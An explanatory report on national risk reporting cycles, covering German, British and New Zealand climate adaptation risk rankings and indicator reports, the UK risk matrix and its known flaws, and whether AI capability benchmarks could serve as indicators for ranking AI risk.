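# National reporting cycles for AI risk: ranked risk analyses and indicator reports

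## What a national risk reporting cycle is

A national risk reporting cycle is a fixed sequence of documents in which a government ranks the country's risks, plans how to address the most pressing ones, tracks indicators to see what has changed, and then revises the ranking. Germany and the United Kingdom have written such a cycle into law for climate adaptation, which means adjusting to the current and expected effects of climate change.

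Governments need a risk reporting cycle because they cannot afford to prepare fully for every risk at once. In *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the UK Government counts 95 risks that would have a national impact, from pandemics to accidental damage to the gas network. What officials know about each risk also goes out of date. For the 2026 edition, the government raised the loss of drinking water to its highest impact score after further analysis pointed to much heavier effects on essential services than it had expected. It also added an entry for failures of digital systems, drawing on the global IT outage of July 2024. The government judges the chance of most risks over five years, but uses two years for malicious risks such as cyber attacks because these can change much more quickly.

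### Risk, hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Ranking risks requires judging both likelihood, the chance that something happens within a stated period, and impact, the scale of the harm if it does. The UK Government, for instance, rates a national power outage as unlikely but still counts it among the country's most significant risks because the harm would be catastrophic.

UNDRR, the United Nations office for disaster risk reduction, defines disaster risk in its terminology entry *Disaster risk* (2017) as the potential loss of life, injury or damage to assets over a given period, which depends on hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk* defines these four terms, which a flood can illustrate. A hazard is the process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause the loss, such as a river rising over its banks. Exposure is the situation of the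 people, houses and other assets that stand where the water will go. The Environment Agency estimates that 6.3 million properties in England are at risk of flooding, and that the figure could reach 8 million by 2050. Vulnerability is whatever makes those people and buildings more susceptible to harm. For example, a tenant may have no right to fit a barrier to the front door or raise the power sockets, and a resident who walks with difficulty has more trouble getting out. Capacity means the strengths and resources that a community can call on, such as pumps, warnings and trained crews.

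PreventionWeb's *Disaster Risk* compresses the relation into a product:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

For example, suppose a river has a 1% chance each year of flooding a plain with 2,000 homes, and repairs after a flood average £30,000 per home. A flood would cost £60 million, so the expected loss is 1% of that, or £600,000 a year. If a developer builds another 1,000 homes on the plain, the expected loss rises to £900,000 a year, even though the chance of a flood is the same. If the owners then fit flood doors and raise their electrical sockets, reducing the average repair bill to £20,000, the expected loss returns to £600,000 a year. An official who monitored only the river gauge would have missed both changes.

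In the example, the likelihood comes from the hazard, and the impact comes from exposure and vulnerability. Real cases are less clear-cut. UNDRR defines risk only as "a function" of the four components, not as a simple product, and acknowledges in its commentary on the definition that many of the losses are difficult to quantify. It uses the term "residual risk" for the risk that remains even when effective measures are in place. The homes behind the new flood doors are still at some risk, and the town still needs emergency crews. A government can therefore rarely remove a risk from its list because it has acted on it, and has to keep reviewing it.

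### Two documents with different uses

A ranked risk analysis is a periodic government assessment that puts risks in an order, or in tiers, so that ministers can decide what to act on first. A disaster risk assessment, in UNDRR's definition, determines the nature and extent of a risk by analysing hazards and the existing conditions of exposure and vulnerability. A government could assess a hundred risks this way and still not know which to fund first, so a ranked analysis also compares them. The *Climate Impact and Risk Assessment 2021 for Germany* (2021), published by the German environment agency UBA, examined 102 effects of climate change. UBA reports that it found a very urgent need for action on 31 of them, based on the size of the risk and how long adaptation takes.

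A ranked risk analysis reflects the information available when it was completed. It cannot show whether money spent since then has helped, or whether a risk in the middle of the list has started to rise. One remedy would be to repeat the whole analysis every year, but that would be expensive, and much of the work would only confirm the previous year's ranking.

An indicator report is a recurring publication that tracks a fixed set of indicators. Each indicator is a defined measure, taken the same way each time, of something a government wants to follow. Examples could include the number of homes on a flood plain or the share of those homes with flood doors. Officials use the report to see what has changed, and it costs less to repeat than a ranked risk analysis. Germany's indicator reports include UBA's *2023 Monitoring Report on the German Strategy for Adaptation to Climate Change* (2023),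 which describes the effects of climate change that data already show.

An indicator report alone does not show which risks matter most. If heatwave hospital admissions and harvest losses both rise by a tenth, a minister cannot tell from those figures which problem deserves the next grant. Without an earlier judgement about what matters, a statistical office will also tend to track whatever is easy to count, and river levels are usually easier to measure than the condition of people's front doors. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, argues that governments adapting to climate change need a varied set of indicators to understand the different sources and drivers of risk. A ranked analysis gives them a reason for choosing one set over another. *National climate change adaptation*, a survey of how developed and developing countries monitor their adaptation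 policies, lists risk assessments and indicators as separate tools.

Several other kinds of document resemble these two but serve a different purpose. A public inquiry starts from one event, establishes what went wrong and makes recommendations. The work may continue long after the inquiry reports. The UK Government, for example, responded in January 2025 to the first report of the country's COVID-19 Inquiry and later published an update on how it was carrying out the recommendations. But such an update covers one panel's advice about one disaster, so it isn't a basis for deciding whether pandemics still deserve more money than floods.

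A company's risk register often looks much like a government's, including the grid of likelihood against impact, but it counts losses to the company rather than to the public. A chemical firm will record a river spill as a fine, a clean-up bill and lost production, whereas a government has to count the harm to drinking water in the town downstream. The firm can also keep its register private and drop an entry whenever its managers choose.

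Forecasts are harder to separate from ranked analyses because both concern the likelihood of future events. A forecaster tries to say what will happen or how likely each outcome is. Officials who prepare for emergencies often describe a reasonable worst-case scenario instead, which is the worst plausible version of a risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. The UK Health Security Agency, which builds such scenarios in its *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025), warns that they are ["not a prediction of what is most likely to happen"|S17].

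UKHSA designs its scenarios to help health services and other bodies prepare, so five years without the outbreaks they describe would not show that the scenarios were wrong. It would, however, count against a forecast that those outbreaks were likely.

### The steps of a cycle, and what makes it standing

The *Second Progress Report on the German Strategy for Adaptation to Climate Change*, from Germany's environment ministry (BMUV), divides the country's adaptation process into four phases: describing the change so far, identifying where action is needed, carrying out measures, and evaluating them. Other governments divide the process differently, but the work is much the same. Experts analyse the risks, and ministers use the analysis to set priorities. This step is political as well as technical, because how much risk a society will tolerate depends on its circumstances and values. An action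 plan then assigns measures to the priorities, with a date and someone responsible for each measure. Indicators track both the risk and the measures, and the results inform a revised analysis and plan.

In the flood example, experts might put river flooding near the top of the list because so many homes stand on the floodplain. The government makes it a priority and plans to pay for flood doors in 1,000 homes within three years. The indicator report shows that owners have fitted them in 400 homes, while developers have built 600 new homes nearby. At the revision, officials have grounds to speed up the grants, restrict building, or both.

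A cycle can fail at the link between any two stages. A ministry may write a plan that ignores the ranking, or a statistical office may publish indicators that no minister has a use for. To prevent the first problem, the UK's *Climate Change Act 2008* requires the government's adaptation programme to address the risks in the most recent risk report.

Three features keep a reporting cycle going when ministers lose interest. The first is a fixed interval. British ministers must lay a climate risk report before Parliament within five years of the last one, and if they extend the period, they must publish their reasons and a new date. Germany's *Federal Climate Adaptation Act* (2023) requires a risk analysis at least every eight years and a monitoring report at least every four. The UK Government, by contrast, updates its National Risk Register "at appropriate intervals", so it decides the timing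 itself.

A standing cycle also has a named author, so everyone knows who will write the next report. In the United Kingdom, the Climate Change Committee both advises the government on climate risks and evaluates progress on the adaptation programme for England. Ministers, not the committee, are responsible for carrying out that programme.

The last feature is a duty to respond. The part of the Act headed *The Committee on Climate Change* requires the government to answer the points in each of the committee's progress reports by 15 October of the same year, unless ministers extend the period by order. Ministers may reject the advice, but they must still respond. Without this duty, an indicator report can show the same failure year after year with no consequence.

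### AI capability and the two questions

Artificial intelligence already appears in national risk documents. The UK Government classes it as a chronic risk, meaning a continuous, long-term problem rather than a discrete event. The government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) assesses 26 such risks separately from the register. But to follow AI through a reporting cycle, a government needs something to measure.

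One candidate is capability, meaning what an AI system can do under stated test conditions. The definition includes the conditions because they can change the result. A system that fails a problem when it must answer immediately may solve it when it can search the web or spend an hour running code.

Researchers often measure capability with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which they give to many systems to compare them. For example, if a benchmark has 200 programming problems with automatically checked answers, a system that solves 140 of them scores 70%. "Evaluation" is a broader term for any organised test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. Evaluators can run a benchmark, have specialists try to extract dangerous help from the system, or compare how well people do a task with and without it. Public officials also speak of evaluating a policy, as the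 German ministry does in its fourth phase, meaning that they check whether a programme worked.

A river level is measured in metres, which are the same length at every gauge and in every year, whereas the 70% score applies only to those 200 problems. If the researchers replace half of them with harder ones, the score falls even though the system is the same, and once several systems solve all 200, the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. An indicator can still be useful without a physical unit. Governments use the inflation rate to guide policy, but they can do so only because statisticians have agreed on what goes into the basket of goods and how to change it.

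Capability is also only part of what a risk analyst would want to know. As in the flood example, risk also depends on exposure and vulnerability, while capability bears mainly on the hazard. Exposure depends on how many hospitals, banks and public offices rely on AI systems. Vulnerability depends on whether they could carry on after a system failed, or after an attacker used one against them. A government that published only benchmark scores would leave out both exposure and vulnerability.

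A government that wanted to handle AI as Germany handles climate adaptation would therefore have to settle two questions. The first is whether it can rank AI risks so that competent assessors with the same evidence arrive at roughly the same order, and so that the order is specific enough to change what the government does first. The second is whether indicators can support that ranking even though AI risk has no physical unit. They would have to change when the risk changes and stay comparable from year to year. The answer could be yes to one question and no to the other. Expert judgement might produce a usable ranking without any indicator good enough to show when it is out of date, or a public body might publish careful yearly scores that don't relate to any priority anyone has set.

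## The paired cycle in climate adaptation

Before Germany had a climate adaptation law, its federal government analysed the country's climate risks in 2015 and 2021 and published indicator reports in 2015, 2019 and 2023. The Federal Climate Adaptation Act, in force since July 2024, made both kinds of document compulsory and added a strategy with measurable targets as the step between them. The German cycle has run long enough to show how officials rank a hundred very different risks and how well their indicators cover the highest-ranked ones.

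### What the Act requires

In the climate risk analysis, the government must show which fields, effects and regions face especially acute risks under medium- and long-term climate scenarios. The monitoring report covers what has already happened, and the strategy connects the two. By law, ministries must base the strategy on the risk analysis in particular. They must set targets with deadlines, attach at least one indicator to each target, name federal measures that contribute to it and say how they will evaluate progress. An action plan collects the measures, and the current plan has more than 180, according to BMUV. The next monitoring report must then cover progress on the targets as well as the observed effects of climate change, and the government must publish it a reasonable time before revising the strategy.

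| Document | Who produces it | Longest interval | Latest | Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate risk analysis | Research institutes and federal agencies, for UBA | 8 years | 2021 | 2028 |
| Monitoring report | Working group of all federal ministries, with UBA as publisher | 4 years | 2023 | 2027 |
| Adaptation strategy and action plan | The same working group, led by BMUV | 4 years | December 2024 | 2028 |

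BMUV's *2024 German Climate Adaptation Strategy* (2024), the ministry's summary of the strategy, gives the dates for the next risk analysis and monitoring report. The date for the next strategy follows from the four-year rule. On this timetable, the 2027 monitoring report will check targets based on a 2021 ranking, and the new ranking will come out a year later.

Some of the same people work on more than one document. Konstanze Schönthaler and Mareike Wolf of the consultancy Bosch & Partner helped to write the 2021 risk analysis and also edited the 2023 monitoring report, so at least some of those who developed the indicators knew firsthand how the risks were ranked. The drawback is that the ministries also report on their own progress. Each ministry contributed targets for its own field and is responsible for implementing, funding and monitoring them.

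The Act sets only mild consequences for missing a target. If monitoring points to a missed target, the government must as a rule adjust its measures, but only when it next updates the strategy. A ministry that expects to miss a target may act sooner but does not have to. Citizens cannot sue, because the Act creates no individual rights. The German government's *2024 German Strategy for Adaptation to Climate Change* (2024) adds that every measure depends on the federal budget. Ekkehard Hofmann, a professor of environmental law, describes the Act's rules on monitoring as rudimentary and notes that data collection remains uncoordinated.

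### How 102 climate impacts became 31 priorities

*Climate Impact and Risk Assessment 2021 for Germany* (Kahlenborn, Porst and colleagues, 2021) started with nearly 200 possible effects of climate change. A network of 25 federal authorities cut the list to 102 by asking how relevant each effect was to Germany, whether its relevance had changed in the previous five years, and whether researchers now understood the effect better. The 102 effects fall into 13 fields of action, such as forestry, transport and human health.

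For each impact, the team drew a chain from cause to effect. The chain starts with a climatic driver, such as heat, which serves as the hazard, and adds exposure and sensitivity. Sensitivity is similar to vulnerability and includes factors such as the population's age or a forest's mix of tree species. The team then studied some impacts mainly through published research and others through models, maps and workshops.

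The assessment covers the present, the middle of the century (2031 to 2060) and its end (2071 to 2100). For each future period, the team described an optimistic and a pessimistic case, both from the same high-emissions pathway, RCP8.5. The optimistic case generally uses a value near the bottom of the climate models' results for that pathway (the 15th percentile), and the pessimistic case one near the top (the 85th). The team also combined each case with a projection of population and economic growth. Germany averaged 4.6 days a year above 30°C between 1971 and 2000. By mid-century, that average rises by 4.6 days in the optimistic case and 10.3 days in the pessimistic case.

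Using one pathway makes little difference before 2060, because the pathways are still close together, but it matters a good deal later. At the end of the century, Germany is 3.1°C warmer than in 1971–2000 in the optimistic case, compared with 0.9 to 1.6°C warmer under a low-emissions pathway. The optimistic case is therefore a favourable result under continued emissions.

Members of the network then rated the risk from each impact as low, medium or high. They considered only the adaptation measures already in place and had no further criteria for the three levels. The team thought a finer scale would be unworkable for such different impacts. It also rejected a common measure across sectors, partly because that would have meant weighing people, the economy, the environment and cultural heritage against one another, which the team regarded as ethically problematic.

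The network reached its ratings by the Delphi method, in which experts give their judgements in writing, see the results and respond over several rounds. UBA's contractors consulted members individually and took up objections in writing or by telephone. Members rated their certainty on a four-point scale from very low to high. It averaged medium for mid-century and low for the end of the century. Members also estimated whether large-scale adaptation would take under 10 years, 10 to 50 years or more than 50 years to work.

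The team turned these judgements into classes of urgency by a fixed rule, using the ratings from the pessimistic case:

| When the risk arises | If the risk is high | If the risk is medium |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Very urgent | Urgent |
| Mid-century | Very urgent if adaptation takes over 10 years, otherwise urgent | Urgent if adaptation takes over 10 years |
| End of century | Very urgent if adaptation takes over 50 years, urgent if it takes 10 to 50 | Urgent if adaptation takes over 50 years |

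The rule classed 31 impacts as very urgent and 23 as urgent. The network rated only heat stress as a high risk in the present. The other 30 very urgent impacts reached that class because of the risks experts expected later in the century and how long they thought adaptation would take. For instance, inland goods shipping is very urgent because low water could make the risk high by mid-century and many measures could take up to 50 years. It would have been one class lower if the experts had judged that the measures would take nine years.

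This ranking is by tiers, so the 31 very urgent impacts are not ordered among themselves. The team considered adaptive capacity, meaning the ability of people and systems to adjust, only after it had picked them. For 33 selected risks, the network estimated how much risk would remain after the measures in the government's 2020 action plan, and how much after more far-reaching ones. The team used these estimates to sort the very urgent impacts into five groups. Three were based on what the impacts needed: carrying out existing plans, developing new measures, or looking for more radical solutions. The other two were for impacts where the evidence was too uncertain. The sorting depended on how much remaining risk the team treated as acceptable. With the thresholds it chose as an example, existing plans were enough for only four impacts, and 13 fell into the uncertain groups. Kahlenborn and colleagues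 report that the results were highly sensitive to those choices.

Heat stress illustrates the whole path from climate driver to the need for further action. The driver is more frequent and longer heatwaves. Dense inner cities increase exposure, and a growing number of people over 75 makes the population more sensitive. The network rated the present risk as high, which made it very urgent without any calculation of adaptation times. In the pessimistic case, the 2020 measures could reduce the risk to medium-high by mid-century, and further measures could reduce it to medium. The team's example allowed at most a medium risk in that case, so the existing plan would fall short.

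The published record doesn't show whether another group of experts would have arrived at the same 31. It contains only the ratings that the network agreed on, so readers can't see how far apart the members were at the start. Kahlenborn and colleagues find some reassurance in the 2015 analysis, which produced similar risk profiles for most impacts. But ratings had risen since then for almost half of the impacts and fields, and the risk of lost harvests went from low to high. The team attributes such increases to a later assessment period, less favourable projections, better knowledge and greater awareness of climate change. The increases may be justified, but a change in the ranking doesn't necessarily reflect a change in the risk itself.

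### What the 117 indicators measure

The 2023 monitoring report contains 117 indicators. UBA counts 67 impact indicators, which describe effects of climate change, and 45 response indicators, which describe adaptation measures or conditions that support them. Tree deaths are an impact, and public money for converting forests to hardier species is a response. The other five indicators apply to all fields. The report's own list has 66 impact and 46 response indicators, with the same total.

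"Heat stress in urban areas" is an impact indicator that compares the number of hot days and tropical nights in Berlin, Frankfurt and Munich with the national average. On a hot day the temperature reaches 30°C, and on a tropical night it never falls below 20°C. In 2018, Germany averaged 20.4 hot days, while Frankfurt had 42. UBA labels the indicator a case study, its term for data that cover only some places and show what a national indicator could look like.

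The number of hot days doesn't measure harm to people, so the monitoring report also has an indicator of heat-related deaths, which shows about 19,300 for 2018 to 2020. Two response indicators track the national heat warning service and public awareness of the dangers of heatwaves. Officials need to read these indicators together because a fall in deaths could come from better protection or just from milder weather. The German government, for example, cites about 4,500 heat deaths in the summer of 2022 and 3,200 in 2023.

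UBA applies the same statistical test to every suitable series to decide whether an indicator is changing. It looks for a straight-line trend if the series has at least seven data points. With at least 13, it also looks for a trend that reverses, and with at least 30, for sudden breaks. The analysts then judge whether a trend is favourable, unfavourable or impossible to assess. For instance, oilseed rape now flowers earlier because of warming, but nobody can say whether that is good or bad in itself.

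Under these thresholds, a new indicator takes years to show a trend. If an agency began an annual series in 2023, it would have its seventh value in 2029. The 2023 report used data up to 2021, so with the same two-year delay the first trend would appear in the 2031 report.

The indicator set changes between reports. Of the 117 indicators in the 2023 report, 64 continue from 2019 with the same method, 25 are revised and 28 are new. UBA also dropped 15 indicators and suspended four, because some had lost their data source and the link to climate change looked doubtful for others. Only a little over half of the 2023 set can therefore be compared directly with the 2019 report, even though thermometers and river gauges supply much of the data.

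Judging by their titles, around 40 of the indicators, or a third of the set, have no physical unit. About 35 of these are among the 51 on the response and cross-sectional lists. Seven of the 35 are sums of money, such as investment in coastal protection. About a dozen record administrative or legal acts, such as landscape plans that consider climate change and land that planners have reserved for flood control. A similar number concern what people know or do, such as whether they have taken precautions against disasters or how many send mosquitoes to a national survey. The rest are the few impact indicators that count insurance claims, market shares or hours of emergency work. Some cases are debatable, since a protected area has a size in hectares but exists because an authority declared it.

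An AI reporting cycle that relied on surveys, budgets and administrative records would therefore not be unusual, but it would lack the other two-thirds. German officials can check a survey on heat awareness against undisputed temperature records, while officials reporting on AI would have no comparable record of capability.

### Priorities without a matching indicator

UBA used the 2021 ranking to decide where it needed new indicators, and says it created them for some of the most urgent impacts. A rough comparison of the titles of the 31 very urgent impacts and the 117 indicators suggests that 17 of the impacts have an indicator that follows at least part of the impact itself. These include heat stress, groundwater levels, forest fires and low water on the Rhine. Five of the 17 depend on case studies. For eight more impacts, the nearest indicator measures only the weather or another condition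 that could lead to harm. The last six have no impact indicator that fits.

| Very urgent impact | Nearest indicator | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Soil erosion by water | Power of rainfall to erode soil | Soil actually lost |
| Heat, drought and similar stress on crops | Soil water on farmland | Condition of the crops |
| Damage to coastal settlements | Height of storm surges | The damage |
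| Failure of flood defences | Peak flow in rivers | The failures |
| Flash floods | Heavy rain in residential areas | Floods and overloaded drains |
| Indoor climate | Cooling degree days, from outdoor temperatures | Temperatures indoors |
| Pollen allergies | Birch and ragweed pollen | Illness |
| Damage to health from UV radiation | UV index (case study) | Skin cancer |
| Spread of invasive species | None in the biodiversity field | Any general measure |
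| Damage to wetlands | Restoration of flood plains (response) | State of the wetlands |
| Wind erosion | None | Any measure |
| Productive capacity of soil | Humus in farmland (response, case study) | The capacity itself |
| Salt in coastal groundwater | None | Any measure |
| Damage to urban vegetation | Green roofs and recreation areas (response) | Health of the plants |

Indicators are clearly most numerous where an agency already keeps a good data series, though a specialist working from the technical fact sheets would probably move a few entries. UBA acknowledges this pattern and warns that the number of indicators in a field does not necessarily reflect the field's importance. In biodiversity, for example, the three very urgent impacts concern invasive species, wetlands and forests, but the three impact indicators track the seasonal timing of wild plants and the temperature preferences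 of birds and butterflies. Only the damage to forests has a well-matched indicator, which comes from the forestry field.

Besides dealing with missing data, UBA has to separate the effects of climate change on forests from those of other factors, such as acid soil, excess nutrients and ozone. River flow is easier to attribute to climate change than the failure of a dyke, which also depends on who built and maintained it. As a result, the indicators tend to measure hazards more than harm, even though harm is the reason an impact is on the priority list.

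### What measurable targets changed

In 2023, the indicators had no quantified targets, so UBA could say that a trend was going in the right direction but not whether it was going far enough. The 2024 strategy was meant to fix this. Its targets concentrate on the very urgent impacts, and each target needs its own indicator. Ministers found the work difficult because adaptation has no common unit like the tonne of CO2 equivalent, which climate policy uses for greenhouse gases.

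Clean Energy Wire's *Germany sets first national legally-binding climate adaptation targets* (2024) reports 34 overarching goals in the draft, most of them for 2030. Some are physical, such as limiting the conversion of land to settlements and transport to less than 30 hectares a day by 2030. Many others are administrative. By the same year, 80% of the municipalities and districts required to produce an adaptation plan are supposed to have one, and researchers are to have put at least 20 products into practical use.

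Another group concerns what people know or do. The draft proposed to raise the number of users of the federal warning app NINA by 30%, from about 14.3 million to roughly 18.6 million. For pollen allergies, it called for "significantly more people" to say they know about helpful measures than in a baseline year that the government had yet to choose. Officials can count app users precisely, but users may ignore the warnings. Officials can't yet say what would count as success on the allergy target.

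The targets link the documents more closely, since a priority now leads to a stated aim and the aim to an indicator. They also change what the indicators measure. A ministry can promise that a town will have a plan, but not that fewer people there will die in the next heatwave, so it has good reason to choose the plan as its target. A government could meet a large share of such targets while the risks that prompted them kept rising. The monitoring report would show this only if UBA keeps the impact indicators alongside the new ones.

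### The British and New Zealand versions

The United Kingdom gives more of the work to an outside body, the Climate Change Committee, which supplies the evidence for the five-yearly risk report and reviews progress every two years. For the third assessment, in 2021, the committee sorted 61 risks and opportunities into four categories: "more action needed", "further investigation", "sustain current action" and "watching brief". Its assessors asked how large a risk was, whether existing and planned action would manage it, and whether doing more in the next five years would bring benefits. They placed 34 of the 61 under "more action needed". Ministers presented the resulting report to Parliament in January 2022, so the next is due by January 2027.

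The German and British assessments define urgency differently. German experts left planned measures out of their ratings, while the British assessors considered whether planned measures would be enough. A town with a high flood risk and a fully funded plan for a barrier could therefore count as very urgent under the German rule and as a case for sustaining current action under the British one. Announcing a plan doesn't change the German rating. The British category is more useful to a minister who wants to know what still needs doing, but the assessors have to judge whether a promised barrier will be built.

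A 2019 amendment to New Zealand's Climate Change Response Act required a risk assessment at least every six years and an adaptation plan within two years of each assessment. It also required the independent Climate Change Commission to report on progress every two years, and a minister to respond. The first assessment, in 2020, listed 43 priority risks and named ten as the most significant. The ten comprised two from each of five domains, including the natural environment, the economy, and buildings and infrastructure. The assessors therefore did not have to decide whether a threat to an ecosystem was more serious than a threat to a town's drinking water. But the third most serious risk in one domain could not make the list of ten, even if it was worse than both of the risks chosen from another.

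### Whether the priorities led to action

The German evidence on this comes mostly from the risk analysis. Kahlenborn and colleagues found that the measures in the 2020 action plan had little potential to reduce some of the selected risks. Many were what the team called soft instruments, such as research, communication and cooperation, which other bodies would have to turn into concrete action. Much of the responsibility lies with the federal states and municipalities, whose own measures the team did not count, so the finding may understate Germany's efforts. Officials had also written the 2020 plan around the 2015 ranking, and it hardly addressed some risks that the 2021 analysis placed near the top.

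In Britain, the Climate Change Committee's 2025 progress report covered 46 adaptation outcomes and rated delivery as good for none of them. New Zealand's commission concluded in 2024 that adaptation was not happening at the scale or pace the country needed. Both countries had a legal timetable, a ranked list of risks and an independent body to check progress. These arrangements made the shortfall public at regular intervals, but ministers still decided how much to spend on closing it.

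## How governments rank risks, and what a rank means

Germany's climate analysis compared only climate risks and sorted them into three levels. The British government has to compare risks as different as rail accidents, terrorist attacks and plant diseases. It scores each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, then plots the two scores on a grid called a risk matrix. The full results are in the classified National Security Risk Assessment, and the National Risk Register is its public version.

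### How officials score a risk

The 95 entries in the 2026 register consist of 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios. Officials add a scenario when another version of the same risk would have substantially different effects or need different planning. Flooding therefore appears three times, as tidal, river and surface-water flooding.

A department or agency owns each risk and begins by describing the risk's reasonable worst-case scenario. Every owner has to do this because the government might otherwise compare the best case for one risk with the worst case for another. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) has published the earlier guidance that gives this reason, written by the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office team then in charge of the assessment.

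The owner then estimates the chance that the scenario will happen at least once in the assessment period. For accidents and natural hazards, the estimate comes from data, models and expert analysis. For malicious risks, analysts weigh an attacker's intent against their capability and the vulnerability of their targets, and express the result as a percentage.

Officials score a risk's impact from 0 to 5 on each of seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, the international order and the environment. They then combine these into one overall score. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025) gives example thresholds for deaths and economic cost, shown here beside the likelihood bands.

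| Score | Likelihood | Impact | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Minor | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Catastrophic | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The top likelihood band starts as low as 25% because the assessment deals mostly with unlikely events. The likelihood and cost scales are both logarithmic, with each step up representing about five times the likelihood or about ten times the cost.

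### How a pandemic reaches its cell

For the pandemic entry, officials describe a new respiratory disease and assume that neither government measures nor changes in people's behaviour slow it down. Half the population, about 33.5 million people, develops symptoms. Of these, 4% (1.34 million) need hospital care and 2.5% (roughly 840,000) die. The emergency lasts at least nine months. The UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026), which adapts this scenario for pandemic influenza, puts the economic cost at £1.9 trillion.

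The death toll is more than 800 times the threshold for the top band, so the impact score is 5. In the 2026 edition, the UK Government puts the likelihood at 5–25% over five years, a score of 4. The only worse cell on the matrix, for catastrophic risks with a likelihood above 25%, is empty.

BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026) notes that the government gives the same two scores to a pandemic and to a failure of water infrastructure or loss of drinking water, which puts them in the same cell of the matrix. BCI, a professional body for business continuity, therefore describes the pair as the most severe risks in the register, and the matrix does not rank one above the other.

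### What a cell leaves out

Ties are common lower down too. The cell for significant impacts with a 1–5% chance holds eight entries, including heatwaves, all three kinds of flooding and a nuclear miscalculation between other countries. The 95 risks take up 73 places on the public matrix because the government groups the most sensitive ones and plots each group's average score. When a group moves, readers can't tell which of its risks changed.

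The top bands have no upper limit, so the matrix also loses information about the largest risks. An accident that killed 1,100 people would get the same score for deaths as the pandemic that killed 840,000. This matters little for deciding which risks need a national plan, but it matters a great deal if ministers want to know how much to spend on each plan.

An overall score also depends on how officials compare different kinds of harm. If a level starts at 201 deaths or at a cost of £1 billion, those two harms count equally on that scale. Dividing the lowest cost at each level by the lowest number of deaths gives about £1 million per death at level 1 and about £10 million at level 5. The government does not present its thresholds as a price on life, and deaths and cost are only two of its many measures. But any single score for such different harms involves a comparison of this kind, which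 the German team declined to make. The UK Health Security Agency uses some different measures and thresholds, such as a top band for deaths that begins at 5,001. It reports that its impact scores differ slightly from the register's even when both use the same scenario.

The different assessment periods, two years for malicious risks and five for the rest, also make malicious risks look somewhat less likely than other risks on the same matrix. For example, a cyber attack with a 4% chance over two years gets a likelihood score of 3. If the threat stayed constant, its chance over five years would be about 10%, and a natural hazard with that chance would score 4. The UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies chapter 3* (2015) describes how officials avoided direct comparison at the time by keeping malicious and other risks on separate matrices. A single matrix is more useful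 for setting priorities across government, but it makes readers more likely to compare numbers that cover different lengths of time.

Readers may also misjudge the distance between cells. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with 2,699 people, using the British register as a model. In the first, participants compared hypothetical flood risks using one of three matrix designs or a short paragraph of text, assigned at random. The matrices were not always better than the text. In the second, people understood the matrix better when its labels grew with the values (1, 5, 25 and so on) instead of running from 1 to 5. The researchers also found a smaller benefit from drawing cells larger towards the top right. The 2025 register does this, but its axes still run from 1 to 5.

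Even a reader who understands the scales would learn only how large a risk is, not how much good it would do to act on it. Suppose the expected loss is £500 million from flooding and £200 million from a computer failure. Spending £50 million on higher flood walls might prevent 5% of the flood losses, or £25 million. Spending the same amount on backup systems might halve the losses from the computer failure, saving £100 million, so the money would do more good if spent on the smaller risk.

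When the UK government's *National Security Risk Assessment* still sorted risks into three tiers, a factsheet on it said that a higher priority did not automatically mean more resources, since some capabilities cost more than others and some already had enough funding. The German urgency rule accounts for how long measures take to work, which British ministers have to consider separately from the ranking.

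### Cox's criticism of risk matrices

The matrix can also give the same rating to risks of very different size, or rate the smaller of two risks higher. Louis Anthony Cox's mathematical analysis, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%.

A reversal needs nothing more than two losses on either side of a boundary. Take an illustrative matrix with the register's likelihood bands and two impact bands, £1–10 billion at level 3 and £10–100 billion at level 4:

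| | Likelihood | Loss | Likelihood score | Impact score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 4% | £9 billion | 3 | 3 | £0.36 billion |
| Risk B | 1.1% | £11 billion | 3 | 4 | £0.12 billion |

Risk B ranks higher, although the expected loss from Risk A is about three times as large. Their likelihoods, 1.1% for B and 4% for A, fall in the same band, but B's £11 billion cost falls in a higher band than A's £9 billion. The register's own scale puts both cost bands one level higher, so if cost alone determined the impact score, the same reversal would occur between its levels 4 and 5.

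Errors of this kind are limited. If Risk B were two impact levels above Risk A, it would cost at least £100 billion, and even a 1% chance of that is an expected loss of £1 billion. The largest expected loss in Risk A's cell is 5% of £10 billion, or £0.5 billion, so the matrix would rank the two correctly. The matrix is therefore more reliable for separating the top of the list from the bottom than for ordering risks that are close together. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, who examined Cox's concerns using the example of tainted blood, also accept that a matrix can help people distinguish high risks from low ones.

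Cox argues that a matrix can be "worse than useless" when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that more severe risks tend to be less likely. For example, a matrix might have two levels on each axis, divided at a 50% chance and a £500 million loss. It rates a risk as low if both values fall below the dividing lines and as medium if only one does. Suppose that for every risk, the probability and the loss in billions of pounds add up to 0.75. A 60% chance of losing £150 million then rates as medium, with an expected loss of £90 million, while a 40% chance of losing £350 million rates as low, with an expected loss of £140 million. Every low-rated risk in this example has a larger expected loss than every medium-rated one, so an official comparing the two kinds would pick the larger risk more often by tossing a coin than by following the matrix.

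In the British matrix, likelihood does not fall so steeply as impact rises. The average likelihood score in the 2026 edition is around 3 for limited, moderate and significant risks, and between 2 and 3 for catastrophic ones. The matrix is therefore more likely to reverse the order of risks in neighbouring cells than to produce a ranking worse than chance.

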